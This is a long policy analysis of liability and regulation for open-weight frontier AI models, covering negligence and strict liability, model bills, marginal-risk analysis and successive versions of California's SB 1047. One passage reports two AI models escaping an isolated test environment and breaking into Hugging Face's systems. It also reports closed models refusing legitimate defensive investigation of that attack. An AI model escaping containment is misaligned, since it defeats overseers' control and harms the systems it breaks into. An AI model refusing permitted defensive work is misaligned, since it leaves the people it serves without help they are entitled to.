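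California's standard instruction tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation, which is a less exact test than the formula. A developer also could not estimate P with much confidence. The two probabilities in the table differ by a factor of a hundred, and OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss measured what a model could do, not how likely anyone was to use it that way.

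### When not publishing is the only reasonable precaution

Supporters of reasonable-care laws can reply to premise 3 that the standard never requires the impossible. If no safeguard survives fine-tuning, a developer isn't careless for failing to install one that does. Critics can answer that a developer always has one effective precaution, withholding the weights, and that reasonable care may require it if the model is dangerous enough.

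Legal scholars disagree about whether negligence law covers the decision to release a model. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that courts examine how carefully someone carried out an activity, not whether they should have undertaken it. On this view, a court could fault a developer for testing a model poorly but not for releasing it. If Weil is right, a duty of reasonable care alone could hardly ever prohibit publishing a model's weights.

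Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong and cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which a ball hit out of a cricket ground struck a woman in the street. Lord Reid, one of the judges, wrote that if cricket could not be played on a ground without substantial risk, "then it should not be played there at all". The club won because balls rarely left the ground. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

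The drug case gives critics of frontier laws less to worry about than it might seem, because an open-weight model is useful to nearly everyone who downloads it and dangerous in the hands of a few. The cricket case is a closer analogy, since the players enjoyed the game while passers-by bore the risk. Ramakrishnan also accepts that a judge could find no duty when the complaint is simply that a company made a product, but expects few judges to stop such a claim from reaching a jury. Social custom tolerates driving, even unnecessary driving, in a way that it does not tolerate releasing a dangerous AI system.

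Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger, at least for catastrophic risks. It would be odd if a company could escape a duty of care by showing that its model was too dangerous for any safeguard to help. A duty of reasonable care can therefore prohibit the publication of some models, but only those whose added risk outweighs the benefits of publication. It would become a de facto ban on frontier release only if every frontier model failed that test.

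A bar on unreasonable risk has much the same effect as a duty of reasonable care. The main practical difference is that a regulator can enforce the bar before release, while a negligence suit can be brought only after an injury.

### The Future of Life Institute's two model bills

On 24 July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published two model bills, both by Alex Tsalidis. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, the strict liability bill described earlier, declares developing, training and releasing a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity, the legal category that includes blasting. The institute explains in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) why it goes beyond negligence. It doesn't trust the largest AI companies to take reasonable care, and it argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's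 laboratory.

Under this bill, if another frontier developer fine-tuned the model, the victim can recover the full sum from either company, and the two companies then settle their shares. Everyone else is exempt, so in all other cases the original developer pays alone. A developer cannot pass the cost on by contract or defend itself by arguing that the model acted unexpectedly.

The open-weight clause covers only "reasonably foreseeable" harm within five years of release, while the general clause for all frontier developers has neither limit. A court could read the open-weight clause as a concession that makes publishers less liable than hosts, or as an extra liability on top of the general one. The group's summary, under the heading "Open-weight releases carry responsibility", suggests that the group did not intend a concession.

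The bill would also reach well beyond the state that adopted it, because it applies if anyone accessed the model there, even if the harm occurred elsewhere. A developer can block a state's residents from using a hosted service but can't keep published weights out of the state. One legislature could therefore set the terms for every frontier developer that publishes weights, unless a court held that the state had overreached.

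The other bill, proposed in Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, is more open to dispute. It would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan adds that product liability covers commercial distribution, so it almost certainly does not cover weights that a company publishes without a commercial motive. It might cover a company that gives a model away to increase demand for something else it sells. The European Union also has a product liability regime, but it excludes at least some open-source software.

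Under the product liability bill, a developer is not responsible for harm caused by a "substantial alteration" that someone else made, but the definition is so narrow that it gives open-weight developers little protection. The alteration must change the model in a way that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen. Routine fine-tuning doesn't count, and neither does any modification that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". Outsiders have stripped the safeguards from so many published models that no developer could plausibly claim it did not foresee this. The developer also has to prove that the exception applies.

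A victim would still have to show that the model was defective, so liability is not automatic. The bill lists factors for courts to weigh, including whether safeguards withstand removal by fine-tuning, whether the developer tested for this before publishing weights, and whether it can monitor, update and withdraw the model. A publisher can do the testing, but it cannot withdraw other people's copies. Failing on one factor does not settle the case. However, a court may draw conclusions against a developer that fails to produce relevant records, and the records listed in the bill include logs of the model's behaviour. Read literally, this would count against a publisher that lacks logs from copies it never ran.

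Neither bill forbids publication or requires a guarantee. The strict liability bill comes closest to a de facto ban because the only thing a frontier developer could do before release to limit what it might owe is make the catastrophe less likely. A company confident that its model adds almost no risk could still publish it.

### Would strict liability deter anyone?

The case for strict liability is that companies should bear the risks they impose on others. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English judge said that if a dangerous machine cannot earn enough to pay for the damage it does, "it is mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". Strict liability also means that courts don't have to work out which precaution was missing, a question the developer is much better informed about.

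Ramakrishnan's main objection is that this reasoning counts all of an activity's costs but only the benefits its owner can charge for. Vaccine makers had the same problem, and some vaccines were probably withdrawn from the American market before Congress limited the makers' liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) answers that governments should pay for the public benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. In the invented example, a grant of a little over $5 million would make the safer publication worthwhile. But a government would need to estimate the value of each release, and people use general-purpose models in so many ways that Ramakrishnan doubts it could. No such scheme exists for open-weight models, so a strict liability law passed now would take effect without one.

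Strict liability may also deter too little, because a bankrupt company can't pay. The example assumed a publisher able to pay $100 billion. If the company is worth less than $50 billion, its expected loss from a 0.01% risk is less than the $5 million it would earn, so it publishes. A company worth $400 million would publish even at a 1% risk, since its expected loss is $4 million, while the public's is $1 billion. Strict liability would therefore restrain large companies such as Meta and Google far more than a start-up with the same model.

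Negligence law doesn't solve this, since the same start-up would probably publish under either rule, but it does give a company near bankruptcy more reason to be careful. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% chance of disaster, but a disaster would cost $5 trillion with the more profitable method and $1 trillion with the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would destroy the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer method. Under negligence, choosing the safer method might persuade a jury that the company took reasonable care, in which case it would survive.

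Liability of either kind can also discourage testing. A worst-case test that finds danger is evidence that the developer knew about it, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. A developer that doesn't run such tests has less to explain in court. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits are no substitute for rules that make developers investigate before release, with government or independent experts checking the work. Chen et al.'s economic analysis also finds that regulation can do better than liability against extreme risks. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes the effectiveness of the various legal measures as uncertain.

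A strict liability law could therefore stop the largest developers from releasing open-weight models, including some that would do more good than harm, while barely affecting smaller companies that cross the compute threshold.

### Not knowing what a court will say

A developer willing to take reasonable care may not know what it requires. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to publish the weights of an advanced model. Surgeons and bridge builders can point to what competent colleagues do, but few companies have followed the examples an open-weight developer could cite, such as OpenAI's worst-case tests or the framework by Concordia and Z.ai. Even if more companies followed them, a court may still decide that the whole industry's habits are careless.

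AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, argues against relying on existing injury law while these norms are immature. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, objects that Frazier's alternative, a federal moratorium on state AI regulation, risks leaving a regulatory vacuum. Waiting would also delay court decisions, which are one way an industry learns what reasonable care means.

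Ng's worry about juries judging in hindsight applies here, and juries in different states could also reach different answers. In the invented example, publication is reasonable at a 0.01% risk, so the company should owe nothing. If a jury might wrongly find it careless, its expected payment is $10 million multiplied by the chance of that mistake. That payment would exceed the $5 million in earnings only if the mistake were more likely than not. Legal fees, pressure to settle and directors' ordinary reluctance to risk the company, however good the odds, would lower that threshold.

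Insurance normally replaces a small risk of ruin with a predictable premium. Ramakrishnan thinks coverage would be hard to get for a general-purpose model, because it can be misused in too many ways for anyone to list, let alone price. Partly for this reason, courts have refused to hold makers of sound component parts liable for defective finished products.

The exposure also lasts longer for open weights, because published copies remain in use. Under the strict liability bill, someone harmed near the end of the five-year period would have another six years to sue after discovering the injury, so a release in 2027 could lead to a lawsuit in 2038. The bill does not cap compensation.

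These worries can keep a cautious company from publishing a model that the law would have allowed, so they support the critics' case even where developers could meet every duty. It is much less clear how many releases they would prevent. The suits against AI developers that Ramakrishnan lists concern chatbots that companies host, so developers who publish weights have little case law to guide them, but they have continued to publish.

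Uncertainty about liability is also easier to fix than a requirement that developers cannot meet. Judges can dismiss weak claims early, as they already do in other fields. A legislature could protect developers from liability, or cap damages, if they carry out specified tests and publish the results. It could still keep the power to stop the release of a model that fails.

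## Counting only the harm that a release adds

In the example of the company deciding whether to publish, P was the probability of catastrophe that publication added to the existing risk. This added risk is usually called marginal risk. A developer that answers only for harm its release made possible, or much easier, needs to show that the release gave people with bad intentions little they didn't already have. It can show this without controlling every copy of its model, so many open-weight releases would pass the test even if premise 2 is entirely true.

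How much risk a release adds depends on the baseline, meaning what is assumed to be already available. The baseline might be libraries and search engines, closed models with their safeguards in place, or the open-weight models that rivals have published. The same release can add a great deal of risk compared with one of these and none compared with another.

### Six steps for judging a release

Kapoor and Bommasani and their co-authors set out a procedure in February 2024, which they adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats:

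1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this misuse already happens without open models.
3. Establish what already protects people from it, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, after allowing for existing misuse and defences.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
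6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and Bommasani tried the procedure on two kinds of misuse. Automated tools for finding software flaws, some of them free, had long been available to hackers, and defenders could run the same tools first. Kapoor and Bommasani knew of no evidence that criminals had found flaws with open models, so they judged the added risk low. They judged it higher for fake sexual images of real people. Such fakes existed before, but open image models let people with no skill make them of anyone they chose. There were already victims, and many of the models ran on a phone or laptop.

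The team also checked seven earlier misuse studies against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. Those studies weren't necessarily wrong, but none was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk.

The finding on hacking was explicitly provisional and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improved models would not shift the advantage to attackers. By July 2026 an open-weight model, Kimi K3, could sometimes carry out an entire simulated attack on a company network. The procedure still works as a checklist, though its designers warned that it provides no way to weigh benefits against added risk and doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

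### The Commerce Department's conclusion in 2024

The US Commerce Department adopted the same idea a few months later. In July, its telecommunications agency, NTIA (2024), recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without mandating restrictions on them. According to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency based this on a marginal risk analysis.

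NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with published weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from search engines, other technologies or smaller models. The risk also had to come from future releases, beyond the risk from weights already public. Under that last condition, a developer can cite any rival's published model to argue that its own release adds little risk. But the agency added that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. It also warned that because researchers mostly study models that are already out, the evidence for holding a model back might arrive only after its release.

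In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents marginal risk as only one approach and warns that small increases from successive releases can add up to a large one.

Concordia and Z.ai still use this approach in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They would require the most intensive testing, outside audits and continued monitoring for an open-weight model that surpasses the best closed models. A model that matches the best closed models would go through standardised tests, and one well below them would need only simplified tests and industry self-governance.

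### Added harm in the statutes

Legislators have written the idea into law by requiring some link between the model and the harm and by excluding information that people could have found elsewhere.

The March 2024 draft of SB 1047 used an explicitly counterfactual test, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). A capability was hazardous only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model, meaning one above the bill's threshold. The final *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) replaced this test with separate rules on causation and public information. SB 53 changed both sets of rules again, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal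 bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, follows SB 53 closely.

| Text | Link between model and harm | Public sources a developer can cite |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | The harm is significantly harder to cause without a covered model | By implication, anything except covered models |
| SB 1047, final version | The model "caused or materially enabled" the harm | Anything an ordinary person can reasonably find, except covered models and their derivatives |
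| SB 53 | The developer's conduct will "materially contribute" to the harm | Anything public in substantially similar form, except foundation models |
| FRONTIER Act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, but weapons assistance counts only if it is "not publicly available" |

California's legislators added the exclusion to SB 53 by amendment, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) repeats the exclusion's wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law's definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical too.

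"Materially contribute" may be easier to satisfy than the ordinary test of causation, which is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Suppose a criminal uses one company's model when another company's would have served equally well. The crime would have happened anyway, but the model used still contributed to it. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act defines the phrase, so developers can't be sure that the availability of a substitute would protect them. An Illinois bill, HB 3506, is clearer because it counts harm inflicted by another person only if the developer made it "substantially easier or more likely".

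### "A source other than a foundation model"

The exclusion in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act covers information available from "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a model of any size that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, a website or a scientific paper, but apparently not a rival's open-weight model, however old or weak.

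The newer texts are stricter than SB 1047 on this point, even though SB 53 imposes lighter duties. The only comparisons that the final version of SB 1047 ruled out were with covered models and their derivatives. A developer could therefore have cited the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, which fell below the compute threshold, but SB 53's wording does not allow this.

The exclusion also covers only information. The three texts that contain it treat some harmful conduct by a model, such as an attack it carries out with little or no human oversight, as a separate danger. A developer could not use the exclusion to excuse such conduct, even if it were allowed to cite rival models.

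The FRONTIER Act's clause on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons applies only to assistance that is "not publicly available", and it doesn't limit where the public might get it. SB 53 instead uses the phrase "expert-level assistance" and leaves cyber weapons out of the clause. Under the federal bill, a developer could argue that help anyone can get from a rival's published weights is publicly available. The wording supports this, since the drafters put "other than a foundation model" in the exclusion but not in the weapons clause. The objection is that this reading would make the limit on the exclusion nearly pointless, because weapons advice is the main case in which a model could cause a disaster just by supplying information. The bill should specify whether help from another model's published weights counts as publicly available.

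The exclusion's effect depends on the duties attached to it. Under SB 53, a developer that can't dismiss a danger by citing rival models has more to assess and disclose, but it can still publish the weights. The exclusion would matter more in a law that let someone block the release.

### Publishing a model no stronger than Kimi K3

The hardest case for these rules is an American frontier developer about to publish a model no stronger than Kimi K3. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has already released K3's weights, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reported.

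British and American government institutes tested K3's hacking ability in July 2026, before its weights were released. They gave it a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack route that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for hacking in June, reached step 11 on average, while the best American closed models averaged 28.5. On a separate set of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so for about 20. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

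If K3 is part of the baseline, releasing an American model with the same skills adds little risk, because anyone able to run K3 already has access to those skills. A court applying ordinary negligence law could consider this when estimating the added risk. If the baseline includes only non-AI sources such as textbooks, which can't carry out an attack themselves, the same model looks much more dangerous.

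Even then, the developer might not have a catastrophic risk to report under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. Both set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the institutes concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems. The developer would have to consider whether a modified version could do far worse, but it could argue that its model falls short of the threshold without mentioning K3.

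The claim that the American model is "no stronger" also needs separate proof for each danger. The institutes tested only hacking, so their results don't show whether the American model is better at biology. Size also matters, because many more people could run the American model if it did the same work as K3 at a tenth of the size. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the choice between publishing and withholding weights, notes that a release can narrow the gap between well-resourced and poorer actors while raising the total amount of dangerous capability. It recommends that a company ask which users a release would newly enable and what substitutes those users have.

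A developer whose model is similar to K3 in size and skills therefore has a good case for publishing it under a reasonable-care standard. SB 53's narrow exclusion would deny the developer one convenient argument but would not forbid the release. A law that excluded K3 from consideration and let officials block releases would be harder to defend, since it could stop the American model while the same abilities remained available to download.

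### When each release excuses the next

Once the American model is out, it becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so a slightly stronger model counts as adding only the difference. If the law in the $100 billion catastrophe example allowed each release that added no more than 0.05 percentage points to the risk, ten releases could add half a percentage point, or $500 million in expected harm, without anyone breaking the rule.

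Something like this may already have happened in biology. OpenAI tested several models on the practical, hard-to-write-down knowledge that laboratory work requires. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model, and that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. None of them added much compared with the others, but the best models on the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A comparison among rivals can therefore look reassuring while all of them approach expert level. A test score doesn't measure real danger, though, and an attacker needs more than knowledge.

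GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that standards can erode slowly in this way, or suddenly if one company lowers its safeguards and many others follow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the gradual version "risk creep". The remedy is to use a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, before the current models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers don't consistently say which kind of baseline they use.

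The words "other than a foundation model" in effect make the law use a baseline without AI, at least for information. Whatever the drafters intended, the best argument for these words is that they stop a developer from using its rivals' releases as an excuse. The drawback, as in the Kimi K3 case, is that a company may have to answer for a danger that it can't reduce by holding back. The Frontier Model Forum likewise notes that a fixed standard could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

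If two companies are ready to publish similar models in the same week, each can argue that its release adds no risk because the other's is coming. If both arguments are accepted, neither company is responsible for the risk they add together. NTIA's condition avoids this by counting only weights that are already public, so the first company to publish can't use the argument. But the condition helps little if that company is abroad and beyond the practical reach of American courts, because every later developer can cite its model.

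The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues that counting only added harm discourages cooperation between developers, who should agree that none of them will build unacceptably dangerous systems. It adds that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one company's share of the risk should still be a third to a tenth of the total. That calculation works if each developer contributes separately to the danger, but not if their models are close substitutes, because removing any one of them would then change almost nothing. In that case, the objection about cooperation is much stronger than the arithmetic.

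Part of the ratchet comes from an unfair comparison, in which a company subtracts its rivals' models from the harm of its own release but not from the benefit. If nine similar open-weight models are already public, a tenth adds little risk and little benefit. NTIA defined marginal benefits alongside marginal risks for this reason. An American alternative to K3 could still benefit customers who won't use a Chinese model, but its developer would have to make that case specifically.

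### Who has to prove the added risk

All of this assumes that someone can measure marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that estimating the effect of a release is complex and depends on context. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it remains unclear how much more risk open-weight models will pose than closed ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published almost three years after Kapoor and Bommasani's procedure, reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

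Developers could do better with existing methods. They can remove refusals from their own model and the best published weights, give every model the same hostile fine-tuning, and then run the same dangerous-capability tests on the models and on people with a search engine. OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss did not give every model the same hostile fine-tuning. These tests would show what abilities a release adds, but not how often anyone would use them.

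Because uncertainty remains, it matters who has the burden of proof. If a regulator must show that a release adds unreasonable risk, most releases will go ahead, perhaps including a bad one. If the developer must show that it adds none, almost no release could pass, and the rule would come close to the guarantee that critics fear. Requiring developers to publish a careful comparison avoids both results but leaves the final decision with them.

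### Whether open models help defenders or attackers

Marginal risk can also be negative, because a release that helps defenders more than attackers reduces the total danger. A law based only on misuse would not account for this benefit.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives an example from July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face first tried using Anthropic's closed models to investigate, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. The company then used a compressed version of the open-weight GLM-5.2, which helped it work out how the intruders had got in.

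The example shows that safeguards can get in a defender's way at a bad moment, but it is weaker evidence that defenders need weights to be public. A closed developer could give known security teams a version with fewer refusals. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* suggests emergency access for users with credentials, or a vetted model that an organisation runs on its own machines without the weights being published. But somebody has to arrange such access before the emergency, and smaller organisations may never get it.

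Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the general claim in the July 2026 industry letter that broad access favours defenders. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and his main example is biology. He argues that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. Amodei sells closed models and so has an interest in the answer, but the difference is real. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, while a vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and injected.

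Amodei wants testing before release to settle such questions, for both open and closed models. Testing can establish whether a model gives dangerous help in biology, but not how fast a country would produce a vaccine or how many companies would install a patch. A decision on a model that is useful to both attackers and defenders will therefore still rest partly on judgement about how defenders would respond.

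## How California's SB 1047 treated modified models

Critics developed the argument about published weights most fully against SB 1047, and Senator Wiener and his colleagues kept rewriting the bill in response. Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the last of ten amended versions to 22 August. Understanding AI noted that by July some critics were attacking provisions Wiener had already removed. Whether SB 1047 would have been a de facto ban depends on the version.

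### The first version

The bill as introduced required developers to decide, before training a covered model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability, such as giving significant help with a weapon of mass destruction. The developer then had to certify the basis for this conclusion under penalty of perjury.

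A capability counted even if it "would not manifest but for fine tuning" and other changes by outside experts trying to bring it out. A model that refused every dangerous request could therefore fail because of how someone else could modify it. This was a sensible rule for testing. OpenAI later tested gpt-oss in much the same way, but only to estimate how far one kind of attacker could get. The bill called for the developer to rule out the possibility of such a capability, with a margin for safety, and to make a first attempt before the model existed.

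A developer that could not make the determination could still train and release the model, but under heavier duties. It had to put reasonable safeguards in place to stop people from using the model or any derivative to cause critical harm, and from creating a derivative that was used for such harm. It also had to keep reviewing its safeguards, as far as reasonably necessary to ensure that users "cannot remove or bypass" them. A developer that published its model's weights had no obvious way to comply with that last duty.

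People who modified the model had almost no duties, because the main ones applied only to developers of non-derivative models. A model was non-derivative only if it had been trained entirely independently. Even if an outsider spent more on further training than the original developer had spent, the result would still have been a derivative. Mowshowitz supported the bill but considered this its biggest flaw. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, written after the June redraft, Mowshowitz said the old wording could have made anyone who published weights fully liable for unrelated models that others later built on them.

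The shutdown duty was just as broad on its face. Until a developer had made a positive safety determination, it had to be able to stop the model, including all copies and derivatives, on every computer "within custody, control, or possession of a person". The drafters did not specify that this person had to be the developer. Mowshowitz had always read the duty as covering the developer's own copies, but a literal reader could conclude that it covered every copy in the world. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, called the required ability a "kill switch".

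The critics' argument works well against this version. It made the original developer responsible for other people's modifications, which the developer could not prevent, and set a standard close to a guarantee. The one exception let a developer make the determination for a model that scored lower on all the relevant benchmarks than another model that already had one. A company publishing weights somewhat behind the frontier could have relied on a stronger closed model, provided that the closed model's developer had first ruled out the danger. The exception would not have helped the leading open-weight model if it was also the leading model overall.

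### Objections and the supporters' answer

The California Chamber of Commerce called the determination a catch-22 because a developer had to judge a model's safety before training it but could test it only afterward. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, quotes this objection and accepts much of it. The Chamber was right that the lighter route was hard to use for a frontier model, but it went too far in concluding that nobody could train one at all, since a developer without a determination could go ahead under the heavier duties.

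The Chamber also argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, not with a developer who could not foresee or block every use. This objection applies to any version of the bill that makes developers responsible for derivatives.

Some supporters answered that a model unable to pass should not be published. In August, Mowshowitz argued in *Guide to SB 1047* that the bill would stop a release only if the model made a catastrophe substantially more likely, the attacker could not have caused it by other means, and the developer could not reduce the risk with reasonable care. Mowshowitz wrote that if this rule held back more open models than closed ones, it would do so only to the extent that open models were more dangerous. Kohler reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who also backed the bill, argued that open models carry risks of irreversible harm that licence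 terms cannot remedy.

Mowshowitz's argument is a good defence of a rule that measures danger accurately, but it does not fit the first version of SB 1047 well. Under that version, a model could fail the determination without being dangerous. It failed if the developer could not rule the danger out, which is normal for a new kind of model. Mowshowitz was defending the August version, which had a different standard.

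### Shutdown of copies the developer controls

In April the California Legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. The changes that mattered most to publishers of weights began with the 5 June redraft of its *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

The June amendments replaced "a person" in the shutdown clause with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. They also excluded models obtained under a standard licence without separate negotiation. The Chamber of Commerce found the exclusion hard to interpret, and the Assembly committee simplified the clause two weeks later. In the committee's version, a full shutdown applied to training, the covered model, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The final text applies that qualifier to the covered model too.

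These changes address the part of the critics' argument about shutdown, which is that nobody can switch off published weights. After June, the bill no longer required anyone to do so. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explicitly says that the shutdown duty does not cover other people's copies of a published model.

Fei-Fei Li worried that few people would build on a model its maker might switch off. That objection is therefore much weaker against the final text. A business that depends on a hosted model could lose access in a shutdown, but one that had downloaded the weights would keep its copy. A business running its own copy might still lose rented computing power, because the bill required operators of large clusters to be able to shut down a customer's models, though only for customers using enough computing to train a covered model.

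The redraft did not address the danger that had motivated the clause. Mowshowitz complained that open models had been exempted from an important safety requirement, and thought it absurd that people kept calling that requirement a ban on open source.

### When a modified model becomes somebody else's

The June redraft also set the first limit on responsibility for fine-tuned models. Previously, a model was exempt from being a derivative only if it was trained independently. Under the redraft, a model also stopped being a derivative if someone fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the computing power used to train the original. Developers who allowed fine-tuning had to give others enough information to work out whether their fine-tuning exceeded that threshold.

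The Assembly committee replaced the 25 percent threshold with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The two are close for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, since a quarter of that is 2.5 × 10²⁵. For a model trained with ten times as many operations, a quarter would be 2.5 × 10²⁶, so the fixed threshold relieved the original developer much sooner.

Even so, the committee's analysts doubted that developers could meet the remaining requirement. The original developer had to guarantee that its model would stay safe after fine-tuning with up to nearly a third of the original computing, and the analysts wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible." According to leaked figures that they considered roughly right, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said that fine-tuning began to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which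 is one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training tokens. The committee responded by letting a state body adjust the threshold from 2027.

In August Wiener added a minimum cost, so that fine-tuning created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no obligations as a developer, and that no agency could lower that figure. He added that one person's fine-tuning would not count towards another's total, so people who downloaded a model would not have to find out how much work others had done on it.

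Because of the thresholds, premise 1 (the claim that the original developer is responsible for modified copies) does not hold for the largest modifications. It still holds for the kind critics feared, a cheap modification that strips out the safeguards.

The $10 million minimum could increase the original developer's exposure. Under the June rule, anyone who used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to modify a model took over responsibility for it, whatever the cost. Mowshowitz expected that much computing to cost less than $10 million by 2027. If he was right, a company could then exceed the June threshold without becoming responsible for the model, and the amount of training it could do would grow as computing became cheaper. The minimum protects small modifiers, and on the sponsors' reading it does so by leaving the original developer responsible for more modified models.

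### A $20,000 modification and a $12 million one

Suppose a company spends just over $100 million to train a model with slightly more than 10²⁶ operations, then publishes the weights. Someone else spends $20,000 on fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals. At the company's price per operation, $20,000 buys 2 × 10²² operations, or 0.02% of the original training compute. The outsiders who made Dolphin used a similar share.

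Another company spends $12 million adapting the model for its own customers, using slightly more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That much computing would have cost about $30 million at the original price, so the example assumes that the price has since fallen by 60%.

| Version of SB 1047 | Who answers for the $20,000 model | Who answers for the $12 million model |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | The original developer | The original developer |
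| 5 June 2024 | The original developer, since 0.02% is far below a quarter | Not the original developer, since about 30% is more than a quarter |
| Final version | The original developer, on the sponsors' reading | The second company, which passes both the computing and the cost test |

Without the fall in prices, $12 million would buy only 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the original developer would be responsible for both models under all three versions of the bill. Even with the fall in prices, the original developer would still have to consider the second company, because the final text required developers to describe how they tested for the possibility that someone would use their model to create another covered model in a dangerous way.

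The stranger has no duties under any of the versions, although ordinary criminal and injury law would still apply.

### Whether the cheap modification stayed with the original developer

Wiener replied that key requirements applied only to models the developer controls. Under the final text, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), that was true of some duties, but others extended to copies held by other people.

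| Duty of the original developer | Modified copies it covers |
|---|---|
| Protect against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | Those the developer controls |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | Those the developer controls |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Those the developer controls |
| Test for the risks that modification creates | All |
| Take reasonable care to add safeguards against critical harm | All |
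| Take reasonable care to make harm traceable to the model | All, "to the extent reasonably possible" |
| Withhold the model if it poses an unreasonable risk | All |

Only the first three duties included the phrase "controlled by the developer". Its omission matters most in the duty to withhold, which barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or a derivative, would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". The developer could not release the original if the stranger's $20,000 version would create such a risk.

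The Assembly committee extended the duties to derivatives partly to close a loophole unrelated to open weights. Under an earlier version, a developer could have copied its own model onto different hardware and claimed that the copy was an exempt derivative. Extending the duties only to copies under the developer's control would also have closed the loophole.

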